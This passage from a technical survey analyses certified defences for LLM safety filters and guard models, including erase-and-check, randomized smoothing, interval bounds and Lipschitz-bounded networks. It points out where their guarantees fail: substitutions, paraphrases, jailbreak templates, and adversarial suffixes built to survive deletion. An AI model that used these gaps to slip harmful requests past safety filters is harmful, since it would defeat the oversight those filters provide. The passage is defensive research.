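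The test prompts were very short, so these times are shorter than they would be in ordinary use. A 14-token prompt, about the average length of the safe prompts, has 6,475 versions with up to six tokens deleted. A 100-token prompt has 1.27 billion. Protection against scattered insertions is therefore practical only for two or three inserted tokens or for very short prompts, although protecting against suffixes takes little compute.

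### What "92% certified" means

In the 2023 experiments, the Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and the DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 requests held out of its training data. These percentages are also the certified accuracies, because the proof guarantees that if a filter flags an unaltered harmful request, deleting tokens and checking what remains will also flag its padded versions. Researchers can therefore measure certified accuracy without running any attacks. It is the same for every $d$ and every kind of insertion, so the only drawbacks of a larger $d$ are more computing time and more false alarms.

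Certified accuracy therefore depends entirely on which harmful requests are in the test set. Even for requests like those in AdvBench, 120 successes out of 120 are consistent with a true rate of about 97%. The filter had also trained on 400 other requests from the same collection, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of harmful requests.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how much detection rates can depend on the test set. The paper tested probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. Across three language models, the probes flagged more than 99% of AdvBench requests and about 95% of SorryBench requests. When the SorryBench requests were placed inside published jailbreak templates, the probes flagged only 64% to 87%. If erase-and-check used these probes as its filter, each figure would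 be the certified accuracy for its test set.

An average is also a poor guide to the risk from repeated attempts when the filter is random. If Llama 2 flags a request 92% of the time, the guarantee allows an 8% chance of failure on each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through could be as high as 57%. A deterministic filter such as DistilBERT gives the same verdict every time, so repeating an identical prompt doesn't help.

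### False alarms

Every extra text the filter checks is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. For example, "How to kill a Python process" is an ordinary programming question, but deleting the last word leaves "How to kill a Python", which a filter might flag as a request to harm an animal.

In Kumar and colleagues' suffix experiments with up to 20 deletions, the system passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. To help the filters handle fragments, the researchers instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete, and they included shortened safe prompts labelled as safe in DistilBERT's training data.

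The safe prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them when asked for "safe and useful prompts", and they covered subjects such as Marie Curie and Halloween traditions. They averaged about 15 tokens, so 20 deletions would remove most of the prompts entirely. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about long prompts or harmless questions on dangerous subjects.

More checks make false alarms harder to avoid. If the filter's mistakes were independent, passing 97% of safe prompts after 21 checks would require an error rate of about 0.15% per text. Covering three scattered insertions in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks, which would require an error rate of about one in 5.5 million. Mistakes on similar texts tend to occur together, so the real requirement is less strict. Still, Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster with inserted blocks than with suffixes, and the researchers stopped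 at 12 deletions.

Some false alarms are unavoidable, because one added word can make a harmful request harmless. A system that is certain to block "how to poison a dog" with any one word inserted must also block "how not to poison a dog". Chen and colleagues point out that erase-and-check would also block a harmful request followed by a suffix asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, though the suffix arguably makes the request harmless.

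No system that gives the same guarantee for the same filter can have fewer false alarms than erase-and-check. Erase-and-check blocks only prompts that consist of a text the filter flags plus at most $d$ added tokens in the permitted places, and the guarantee requires blocking all of these. To reduce false alarms, an operator must use a better filter or accept a guarantee that covers less.

Doda's experiments suggest how bad a filter can be if nobody has trained it on fragments. Because a token's vector usually depends only on the text up to that point, one pass through a prompt produces a vector for every shortened version that ends earlier. Applying a probe to all of these vectors and taking the highest score is close to erase-and-check for suffixes of any length, at almost no extra cost. (The match isn't exact, because chat systems add formatting tokens after the user's text.)

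This rule flagged every jailbreak prompt, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. For the Llama model, the probe's score on XSTest averaged 0.229 at the end of the prompt, while the highest score anywhere in the prompt averaged 0.998. The probes were trained only on vectors from the ends of prompts. Training them on earlier positions too might help, as training on fragments apparently did for DistilBERT.

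Doda got better results by fitting one statistical model to the vector sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checking which model fitted a new prompt better. This method flagged 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. However, its score is an average over the whole prompt, so added tokens can dilute the harmful part, and the proof for erase-and-check no longer applies.

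### Edits that the guarantee doesn't cover

The proof requires every token of the original request to be present in the altered prompt. If someone misspells, replaces or omits one word, deleting tokens cannot recover the original request. The filter may still flag one of the shortened texts, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes for future work.

Erase-and-check could cover some substitutions, because deleting a substituted token leaves the original request with one token missing. If the filter flags every version of a request with one token missing, then erase-and-check with deletions anywhere in the prompt will block the request after any single substitution. For a 16-token request, an operator could verify this with 16 runs of the filter. But many requests would fail this test because removing a single word makes them harmless. For example,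 a good filter shouldn't flag "how to poison a dog" without the word "poison".

The guarantee can fail even when an edit only adds text. Letters attached to the end of the last word may change how the tokenizer splits that word, and deleting whole tokens might then never recover the original request.

The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases, and it covers jailbreak templates only partly. A template that surrounds a plain request adds one block of text before it and one after. To cover blocks of any length, the system would have to check every continuous passage of the prompt, or 80,200 passages for 400 tokens. Doda found some evidence that such a search could work. Among the jailbreaks that the probes had missed at the end of the prompt, 279 contained a harmful request that Doda could locate automatically, and the probes flagged all 279 at the request itself.

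Other jailbreaks contain no plain harmful request that deleting tokens could uncover. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts, many of which spread the harmful purpose through a role-play scenario. They deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, and the largest deletion averaged about 198 tokens. Across six language models, the attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time at all three deletion lengths, compared with 13.33% without the defence.

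The exact figures are doubtful, though it makes sense that deleting the end of a role-play scenario wouldn't expose a plain harmful request. Three models refused every prompt without the defence but complied with 1% to 11% of them with it. A filter that only blocks prompts can't cause that, so either the answers varied between runs or the setup did more than filter. Pratap and colleagues also report 91 successful jailbreaks for which every shortened version was "unsafe". If that was the filter's verdict, a rule that blocks a prompt when any version is flagged would have blocked them all. One passage of the paper describes erase-and-check as a majority vote, so the researchers may have tested a different rule.

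### Faster versions without the full guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only some of the shortened texts. They first used an automatic search to find suffixes that fooled the DistilBERT filter on its own. Twelve added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate from 100% to zero. They then tested three faster methods against suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

| Method | Harmful prompts detected | Time per prompt |
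|---|---|---|
| Check a random 30% of the shortened texts | over 90% | under 0.03 seconds |
| Delete the token whose removal raises the harmful score most, and repeat nine times | over 94% | under 0.06 seconds |
| Use the filter's gradients to choose deletions, over 100 rounds | 76% | under 0.4 seconds |

The first method has only a 30% chance of including the original request in its sample, so the proof guarantees a detection rate of only 30%, even with a perfect filter. The method detected over 90% because the filter also recognized many prompts that still contained part of the suffix. But the search for suffixes had targeted only the filter. An attacker who knew about the deletions could look for suffixes that keep working when shortened, which might bring the detection rate much closer to 30%.

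In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested a version that checked 20 random variants of each prompt with a language model. It used about 9,000 extra tokens per prompt and took 4.2 seconds, or 0.88 seconds when the checks ran in batches. It also caused GPT-4 to refuse 3.8% of harmless exam questions overall, and 6.9% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One attack based on random search still succeeded 10% of the time against GPT-4 and 25% against Llama 2, down from 78% and 90% without the defence.

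Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, object that erase-and-check is "exponentially computationally intensive" and that an attacker can exceed its maximum length. The second objection is correct. The first applies to scattered insertions, but the computation for suffixes grows only in proportion to $d$. A small filter can also run the checks instead of the protected language model.

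Their alternative splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, has a small classifier label each one, and deletes those that look like part of an attack. This reduced the success rate of leading automatic suffix attacks to below 4%. But the classifier was trained on about 419,000 suffixes made by known attack methods, and it is not guaranteed to recognize suffixes from a new method.

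## Guarantees from bounding the network itself

Randomized smoothing and erase-and-check use only a scorer's outputs, so an operator has to run the scorer many times on each text. Someone who has the scorer's weights can instead calculate a bound on how much an edit could change the values inside the network, and from that how much it could change the score. This calculation needs no sampling and can take as little as one run. It has produced guarantees for small text classifiers, but for transformers of the size that developers use as scorers, the bounds have so far been too loose to give useful guarantees.

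### Boxes around word vectors

The first guarantees of this kind for text, from 2019, used interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in a network with a range. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a text to be swapped for any of up to eight similar words. They took the smallest and largest value of each embedding entry over the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains the embedding of every permitted word. The median film review in their data had $10^{31}$ permitted versions, and the boxes cover all of them at once.

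The ranges then pass through the network. If a neuron computes $a \cdot z + b$ and each input $z_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, its output is at most

$$b + \sum_j \max(a_j l_j,\; a_j u_j),$$

and the lower limit is the same sum with the minimum. If the range for the final score lies entirely on one side of the threshold, no combination of permitted substitutions changes the decision.

With ordinary training, the ranges for a convolutional network (one that processes text through a short sliding window) were so wide that only 0.1% of reviews could be certified. Jia and colleagues therefore added the worst loss that the ranges allow to the training loss, which raised the share of reviews with a certified correct answer to 74.2%. An attack search left accuracy at 75.0%, so the true accuracy under the worst allowed edits lies between these two figures. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from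 89% to 81%.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the number of edits. In one experiment, up to three letters in a sentence from a film review could each be replaced by a letter on a neighbouring key. The sentences were short enough to test every permitted version, up to 1.4 million per sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the paper's small convolutional networks classified correctly.

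| Training | Unedited | After a HotFlip search | Under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| On edits found by HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| On interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The second network fails on slightly more than two thirds of the sentences it classifies correctly when unedited, even though it looks slightly better than the third on the search results alone. This is unusually direct evidence that training against a search can leave many damaging edits in place.

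Neither method extends easily to arbitrary token edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that if any token can replace any other at any position, each box has to contain the whole vocabulary, and the boxes together contain every text of the same length. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoid this by running every single-edit version of the text through the first layer, but a 100-token text has about 5 million such versions. Interval bounds also require a text of fixed length, which makes insertions and deletions a problem.

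### Why the ranges widen with depth

Interval bounds treat the inputs to each neuron as if they could vary independently. Suppose two values $u$ and $v$ each have a range of width 1, and a layer turns them into

$$\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both results have a range of width 1.41. A second identical layer turns them back into exactly $u$ and $v$, but the calculation ignores the connection between its two inputs and gives a width of 2. After 24 such layers, the true width is still 1 and the calculated width is 4,096. (Multiplying Lipschitz constants would give the correct answer here, since each layer preserves lengths. The two methods lose precision in different ways.)

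Attention adds its own looseness. To bound a token's attention weight from above, Jia and colleagues combine the highest possible attention score for that token with the lowest possible scores for all the others:

$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{l_j}}.$$

If 100 tokens all have scores between −1 and 1, the upper limit for each weight is about 7%. These limits add up to almost 700%, although the real weights always add up to 100%. With scores between −3 and 3, each upper limit is 80%.

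Interval bounds can handle a single attention step. Jia and colleagues also trained a small attention model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and certified correct answers for 72.4% of the test pairs. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. BERT has 12 layers, fewer than half as many as a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

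### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed LipsLev to cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The method bounds the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional classifier that takes individual characters as input. The network looks up an embedding for each character, slides a window of ten characters along the text and computes features for each window. It then adds up the features over all windows and converts the total into a score for each class.

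Edit distance compares texts, but the layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measure changes between layers with a version of edit distance for vectors. Substituting one vector for another costs the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. For a network with one convolutional layer, their bound on how far one edit can move the gap between the scores of classes $y$ and $y'$ is

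$$G = \|w_y - w_{y'}\| \cdot \Big(\sum_{s=1}^{q} \|K_s\|\Big) \cdot M(E).$$

$M(E)$ is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. $K_s$ holds the weights for position $s$ in the window, $q$ is the window's width, and $w_y$ holds the final weights for class $y$. The sum appears because each character appears in $q$ windows, once at each position.

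Ordinary training gives a large Lipschitz constant. On a film review task, one network trained this way had 87.2% accuracy and a constant of 129, and none of its decisions could be certified. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's own factor throughout training, so the whole network's constant is at most 1. The certified radius is then the margin rounded down, which takes a single run of the network to compute. On the same task, this method reduced accuracy to 66.6%.

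Penalizing a large constant worked worse than dividing by it. With a strong penalty, one network had 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, about what a classifier would get by giving every review the same label.

The table shows the percentage of test items that the network classified correctly in AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. Each edit changes one character.

| | No edits | Any one edit | Any two edits |
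|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev's certificate | 74.80 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| Interval bounds | 74.80 | 29.10 | not possible |
| Testing every edited version | 74.80 | 62.07 | too slow |
| Attack search | 74.80 | 62.20 | 46.47 |

About half of the correct decisions are therefore certified against one edit, and fewer than one in five against two. Testing every one-edit version took 29 seconds per item on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. But LipsLev's ordinary accuracy of 74.80% is low for this kind of task. The smoothed RoBERTa classifier described earlier had 93.3% accuracy on news topics and a median radius of two whole words. Both ordinary and certified accuracy fell with each layer added to the LipsLev network.

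### Where the printed constant is too small

The formula for $G$ is correct for substitutions but gives too small a value for insertions and deletions in the middle of a text. A substitution changes one character in each window that contains it. An insertion or deletion shifts all later characters by one place, so a window that spans the edit can change at many positions.

A small example shows the problem. Let "a" have the embedding +1 and "b" the embedding −1. The network adds the embeddings of the first and tenth characters of each window, replaces negative sums with zero and totals the results. In a text of 40 characters that alternates between "a" and "b", the first and tenth characters of a window always differ, so every full window gives 0. The windows that overhang the ends of the text add up to 9. If we insert an "a" after the twentieth character, five of the windows that contain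 it now give 2, and the score rises from 9 to 19. The weights are all 1 and $M(E)$ is 2, so the formula gives $G = 1 \times (1+1) \times 2 = 4$, but this single edit changes the score by 10.

The figures of 38.80% and 13.93% are therefore guaranteed for substitutions and for characters added or removed at either end of the text, but not for every edit. Trained networks may rarely behave like this example. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every possible single-character edit on AG-News, including insertions and deletions, far more items kept their classification than LipsLev had certified. For two edits, they checked only with an attack search.

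Comparing each window with its counterpart in the original text shows that multiplying the printed constant by 5.5 is enough to repair the guarantee for one layer with a ten-character window. An item with a printed radius of six then has a valid radius of at least one. For a network with 95.90% accuracy on a dataset of long articles of unreliable news, the larger constant certifies 15.83% of the articles for one edit, while the printed formula certifies 88.93%.

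### Transformers with enforced bounds

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer and attention as obstacles. Changing a single character can alter several tokens, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs. An engineer can replace these parts, but the resulting transformer has to remain accurate.

Newhouse and colleagues made three main changes. They removed layer normalization, which can magnify small differences enormously. They divided attention scores by the number of entries in the vectors instead of its square root, which limits how sharply attention can shift. And in a network with $N$ residual blocks, they replaced each residual connection by a weighted average,

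$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. After every training step, they also reduced any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a chosen limit.

The table shows how accurately their transformers with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text.

| Stretch allowed per matrix | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
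|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

With a limit of 1, the internal vectors can't grow and the layers can't magnify a change. Above 1, both can happen at every layer, so the bound multiplies from layer to layer. Matching the ordinary transformer therefore took a bound with 264 zeros and four times as much training text. Bounds that large are little help in judging how smooth the models actually are. The drop to 21.2% is more informative because it shows how much performance was lost by guaranteeing a small constant with this design.

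On Shakespeare's works, a much smaller dataset, a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. Classifying a text as harmful may need less sensitivity than predicting its next word, so a guard model might lose less accuracy under a tight bound, but the experiments didn't include a text classifier.

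Even a bound of 10 would be hard to turn into a certificate for token edits. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two texts by the largest change in any token's embedding, so replacing one token can count as much as replacing all of them. Embeddings in a large vocabulary tend to be roughly equally far apart, so a certificate that covered replacing one token with any other would also cover replacing every token in this way. Only a classifier that gave nearly all texts of that length the same label could have such a certificate. The bound could still be useful against synonym substitutions if the synonyms' embeddings are very close together.

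LipsLev avoids this by summing the changes at all positions, so two edits count for more than one. But in a transformer, one changed token can alter the vectors at all other positions through attention, so the sum can grow with the length of the text.

Later work has not removed these obstacles. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers out of steps of gradient descent, which guarantees a constant of 1 by design. It studies which functions such transformers can approximate, not how accurate they are after training. *BlockCert* (2025) states that nobody can yet prove that all the blocks of a real transformer have a constant of 1 over the full range of inputs, so it assumes this. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed Lipschitz constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable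 to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to keeping training stable than to certification.

### Checking only the last layer of a guard model

The last layer of a transformer is easy to bound, even when the whole network is too hard to bound. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examined guard models that turn the final internal vector $x$ into a score with one set of weights, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. They collected the vectors that 10,000 harmful prompts produced, drew a box around them, and asked whether the guard model would flag every point in the box.

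The answer takes one line of arithmetic. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the lowest score in a box with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, where

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i:\, w_i \geq 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{i:\, w_i < 0} w_i u_i.$$

To get $z_{\min}$, each entry takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. This is the lower bound that interval bound propagation gives for a single layer. Unlike the bounds for deep networks, it is exact, because the entries of a point in a box can vary independently. If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the guard model flags every point in the box.

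Kezins and colleagues trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognize toxic text. For each model, they tried one large box and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. They rotated the boxes to line up with the data, to make them tighter. Every configuration contained a point that the guard model would not flag.

Ordinary testing would have given the same result for the single boxes. Some of the 10,000 harmful prompts scored far below the thresholds, as low as 0.070 with the BERT model, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama. Each box is built to contain the vectors of those prompts, so it was bound to fail.

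Removing the misclassified prompts might not have been enough for a box to pass, because the worst corner of a box can be very far from the data. If each of the 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B's final vector contributed an independent, uniformly distributed amount to the score before the sigmoid, the worst corner's score would be about 110 standard deviations below the average. A failing corner may not correspond to any text, since prompts built from a finite vocabulary produce only scattered points in this space. Kezins and colleagues can't convert such a corner back into a prompt.

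Their second method replaces the box with a probability distribution. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the harmful vectors, with weights $\pi_c$, means $\mu_c$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_c$. The share of this distribution that the guard model flags is

$$\sum_c \pi_c \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - (w \cdot \mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c w}}\right)\right],$$

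where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this coverage with the share of 100 separate harmful prompts that each model actually flagged. The lower threshold is the highest one that would catch all 100.

| Guard model | Coverage, usual threshold | Harmful prompts flagged, usual threshold | Coverage, lower threshold | Harmless prompts flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
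| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. Coverage ranks the models differently from the test, and for BERT the two figures are 31 points apart. Sampling error in 100 prompts can't explain a gap that large, so the fitted distribution probably describes BERT's vectors poorly, unless the test prompts were much easier than the other 10,000. Coverage is only an estimate of how often the guard model flags harmful text, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will flag any particular harmful prompt. With the threshold that gave 100% coverage, BERT also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

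A box that passed would guarantee that the guard model flags any text whose final vector lies inside it, but one token edit might move the vector outside. Even without edits, the single box for Llama contained the final vectors of only 23% of the harmful prompts that Kezins and colleagues had held back when they drew it. Covering edits would require bounding how far each one can move the final vector, and that requires a bound on all the layers this method skips.

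## Why distance in tokens does not match distance in meaning

Most of the certificates described so far guarantee the same decision for every text within a few edits of the original, but some of those texts deserve a different one. A good safety classifier flags "how to poison a dog" but not "how not to poison a dog", which is one edit away. "Ways of killing someone's pet with toxic food" is about as harmful as the original request but shares no words with it, so it is eight word edits away. Any radius large enough to cover the paraphrase also covers the negation.

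### Why no radius fits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe what a better distance would have to do. If $O(x)$ is the correct label of $x$, a distance $d$ is aligned with the labels when

$$O(x) = O(x_1) \neq O(x_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2).$$

The distance must place every text closer to all texts with the same label than to any text with a different one. Edit distance does not do this in the dog example. Requiring the same label within a radius of one edit forces a mistake on the negation, while a radius of zero does not cover the paraphrase.

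Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could label every text correctly by checking whether it was closer to one known harmful text or one known harmless text.

They also used images of handwritten digits to show that a certificate can cover too much. One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, the researchers altered images by hand so that people saw a different digit. The proof was still valid, but it guaranteed the original answer, which was now wrong, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images, about what guessing would give.

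Distance between embeddings of whole texts is a common alternative to counting edits. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested whether edits that change the meaning, such as negations, move an embedding further than edits that preserve the meaning. The meaning-changing edits moved it further for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. This is discouraging for prompt filters because harmful requests are often short. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that embedding models also disagree about which texts are close in meaning, especially in specialized fields.

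Language models often react too little to negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models agreed 29% of the time with statements that people should do things such as rob a store, but disagreed 80% of the time with statements that people should not do them.

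These models were answering questions, but the cause of their errors may also be relevant to scorers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that negation consistently shifted the models' preferences in the right direction, but the shift was often too small to change the answer. Yoon and colleagues reduced the errors with a training objective that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer. Penalties that make scorers smoother do almost the opposite, so a developer who uses them should also test the scorer on negations.

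Paraphrases cause the reverse problem, because they can change much of the wording while keeping the meaning. Some paraphrasing tools let users set how much of the wording to change. *DenMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for AI-written text, varied this setting from 20 to 80. *AdaptDel* (2025), which extends smoothing by random deletion, acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

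### The Human Bound

Chen and colleagues used this mismatch to work out how large a certified radius can be before it forces mistakes. Let $K(x)$ be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove before a harmful request $x$ stops being harmful. Removing it takes $K$ substitutions, and a correct detector must then stop flagging the text. Its decision can therefore stay constant for at most

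$$R(x) \leq K(x) - 1$$

substitutions, a limit they call the Human Bound.

They estimated $K$ by hand for the 50 AdvBench requests in their certification experiments. The resulting upper bound on the certified radius averaged 2.12 tokens, and the average radii in their main results ranged from 1.00 to 2.02. Measured in characters, the bound was 4.04 and the best average radius was 3.84. If the estimates are right, a better proof could add very little for short requests.

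The bound of 2.12 may be too generous. Chen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a request that needs both a harmful action and a target, and they give it $K = 2$. But removing either one is enough, so $K$ should be 1. They may have overestimated $K$ for the real requests in the same way, and nobody annotated those requests independently.

$K$ also counts only removals. Making "Please poison and kill the dog" harmless by removal requires deleting two words, "poison" and "kill", but one substitution, "Never" for "Please", is enough. A correct detector therefore has a radius of zero for this request, although the Human Bound allows one.

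The bound applies to a real detector only if every text it flags within the radius is harmful. A detector that also flags harmless texts can have a larger radius. This probably explains why the Llama-3 detector reached an average radius of 2.76 when GPT-4o filled in the masked words. Because 2.76 is above the average bound of 2.12, the certified radius must have reached at least $K$ for some request. The detector would keep flagging that request even after someone had removed everything the annotators considered harmful, which is evidence of false alarms unless the annotation was wrong.

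### The Bayesian Bound

Random noise imposes another limit because it hides decisive and unimportant tokens at the same rate. If it hides each token with probability $\beta$, it hides all $K$ decisive tokens together with probability $\beta^K$. A detector that doesn't over-flag should pass those copies, so its average score for the harmful request is at most

$$p_A \leq 1 - \beta^K.$$

With 25% noise and $K = 3$, for example, the score can't exceed 0.984. Chen and colleagues put this maximum into their certificate and call the resulting radius the Bayesian Bound.

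For masking, the cap combines with the earlier formula into a simple condition. A certificate can cover $d$ substitutions at threshold $\tau$ only if

$$\beta^d - \beta^K \geq \tau.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, a masking rate can satisfy this for one substitution only if $K$ is at least 5, and for two only if $K$ is at least 9. Light masking makes $\beta^d$ too small, while heavy masking hides the decisive tokens too often. The annotated requests have an average $K$ of 3.12, so masking can't give a typical request a useful certificate at an ordinary threshold unless the detector over-flags.

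In their experiment with repeated requests, Chen and colleagues multiplied $K$ by the number of copies. The table gives average radii at their very low threshold of 0.000046. The certified radii are for the Llama-3 detector with 25% of tokens randomly substituted.

| Copies of the request | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Gap between the bounds | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
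| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 2.20 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.64 | 6.62 |

The certified radius stays within 1.34 of the Bayesian Bound throughout, so most of the widening gap comes from the smoothing method, not from a weak detector. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the chance of noise hiding all the decisive tokens falls from one in 64 at $K = 3$ to about one in a billion at $K = 15$. This contradicts their explanation that noise becomes more likely to remove important information as the request gets longer.

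The radius stops growing because, at this threshold, 25% masking can't cover more than seven substitutions, no matter how many harmful words remain elsewhere in the text. Random substitution has nearly the same limit.

The Human Bound for repeated requests is probably too high as well. It assumes someone must remove the harm from every copy of the request, but changing a few words into an instruction to ignore the rest might be enough.

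Noise that hides important tokens less often could raise the cap. But an edit could change which tokens the system treats as important, which would change the noise. Chen and colleagues leave the design of a practical certificate for such noise as an open problem.

### Guarantees over lists of synonyms

Some certificates, such as Jia and colleagues' interval bounds, allow only swaps between similar words, rather than any edits up to a set number. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets an attacker replace every word of a text at once, but only with listed synonyms. It counts two words as synonyms if their word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, after adjustments meant to push words with opposite meanings apart.

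The method replaces each word $x$ with a random word from a list $P_x$ and averages the classifier's decisions. If two synonyms have similar lists, swapping one for the other hardly changes the random copies. With $q_x$ as the smallest share of $P_x$ that any synonym's list has in common with it, the average score can change by at most

$$1 - \prod_x q_x,$$

where the product runs over all the words in the text. For chains of linked synonyms with no more than 100 words, every word in the chain gets the same list. Then $q_x = 1$, and swapping these words changes nothing at all, which is never the case with masking.

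On film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier had 91% accuracy on unedited text, but a search for damaging synonyms reduced its accuracy to 20.1%. A smoothed BERT classifier had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews, while a smaller network reached only 24.92% on Amazon reviews. The certificate covers any attack that only substitutes synonyms from the synonym table, but it does not cover an inserted "not", a change in word order or a word missing from the table.

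The proof assumes that the synonym table is correct in every context. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticizes earlier methods for treating all synonyms of a word as equally likely replacements, since "excellent" and "admirable" are not equally close to "good". In an example from *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated an airline's response as positive when a sentence called it "thoughtful", but as mixed when the sentence called it "polite". A somewhat lower score seems reasonable because "polite" is fainter praise, though the paper presents the change as an error caused by a near-synonym.

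### What CluCERT proves

CluCERT uses synonyms as noise, although its theorem is about any word substitution. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then keeps $s$ of the remaining $n$ words at random, replaces the others with synonyms, discards copies whose embeddings fall outside the largest cluster, and takes a majority vote. The theorem says that $d$ substitutions can change the average for any class by at most

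$$\gamma \left( 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} \right).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the kept words include at least one edited word. The factor $\gamma$ is meant to tighten the bound for classifiers that often ignore the edit. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the usual bound for masking.

The appendix to an earlier version, *CluCERT* (2025), defines $\gamma$ as a worst case over all permitted edits but then replaces it with the average score on the unedited text. This assumes that the classifier is no more likely to be right when the edited word is visible, which is usually false for a decisive word.

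Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 80% of copies, and each copy keeps 35% of the words. CluCERT certifies the text against one substitution because the margin of 0.6 exceeds $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.56$. But the classifier may be right on every copy that shows the decisive word. If replacing that word makes it wrong on all of those copies, its accuracy across copies falls from 80% to 45%, and the decision changes despite the certificate.

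The synonyms also cause a problem for CluCERT's proof, which requires two texts to produce identical copies whenever none of the edited words is kept. Masks meet this requirement because they hide the words, but a synonym drawn from a dictionary depends on the word it replaces. If someone changes "poison" to "feed", the replacements will differ too. SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the replacement lists overlap, but CluCERT does not.

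Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for masking. These figures are better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees. They also apply to edits to the shortened text, and an edit to the original could change which words the language model keeps.

### Guarantees about average risk

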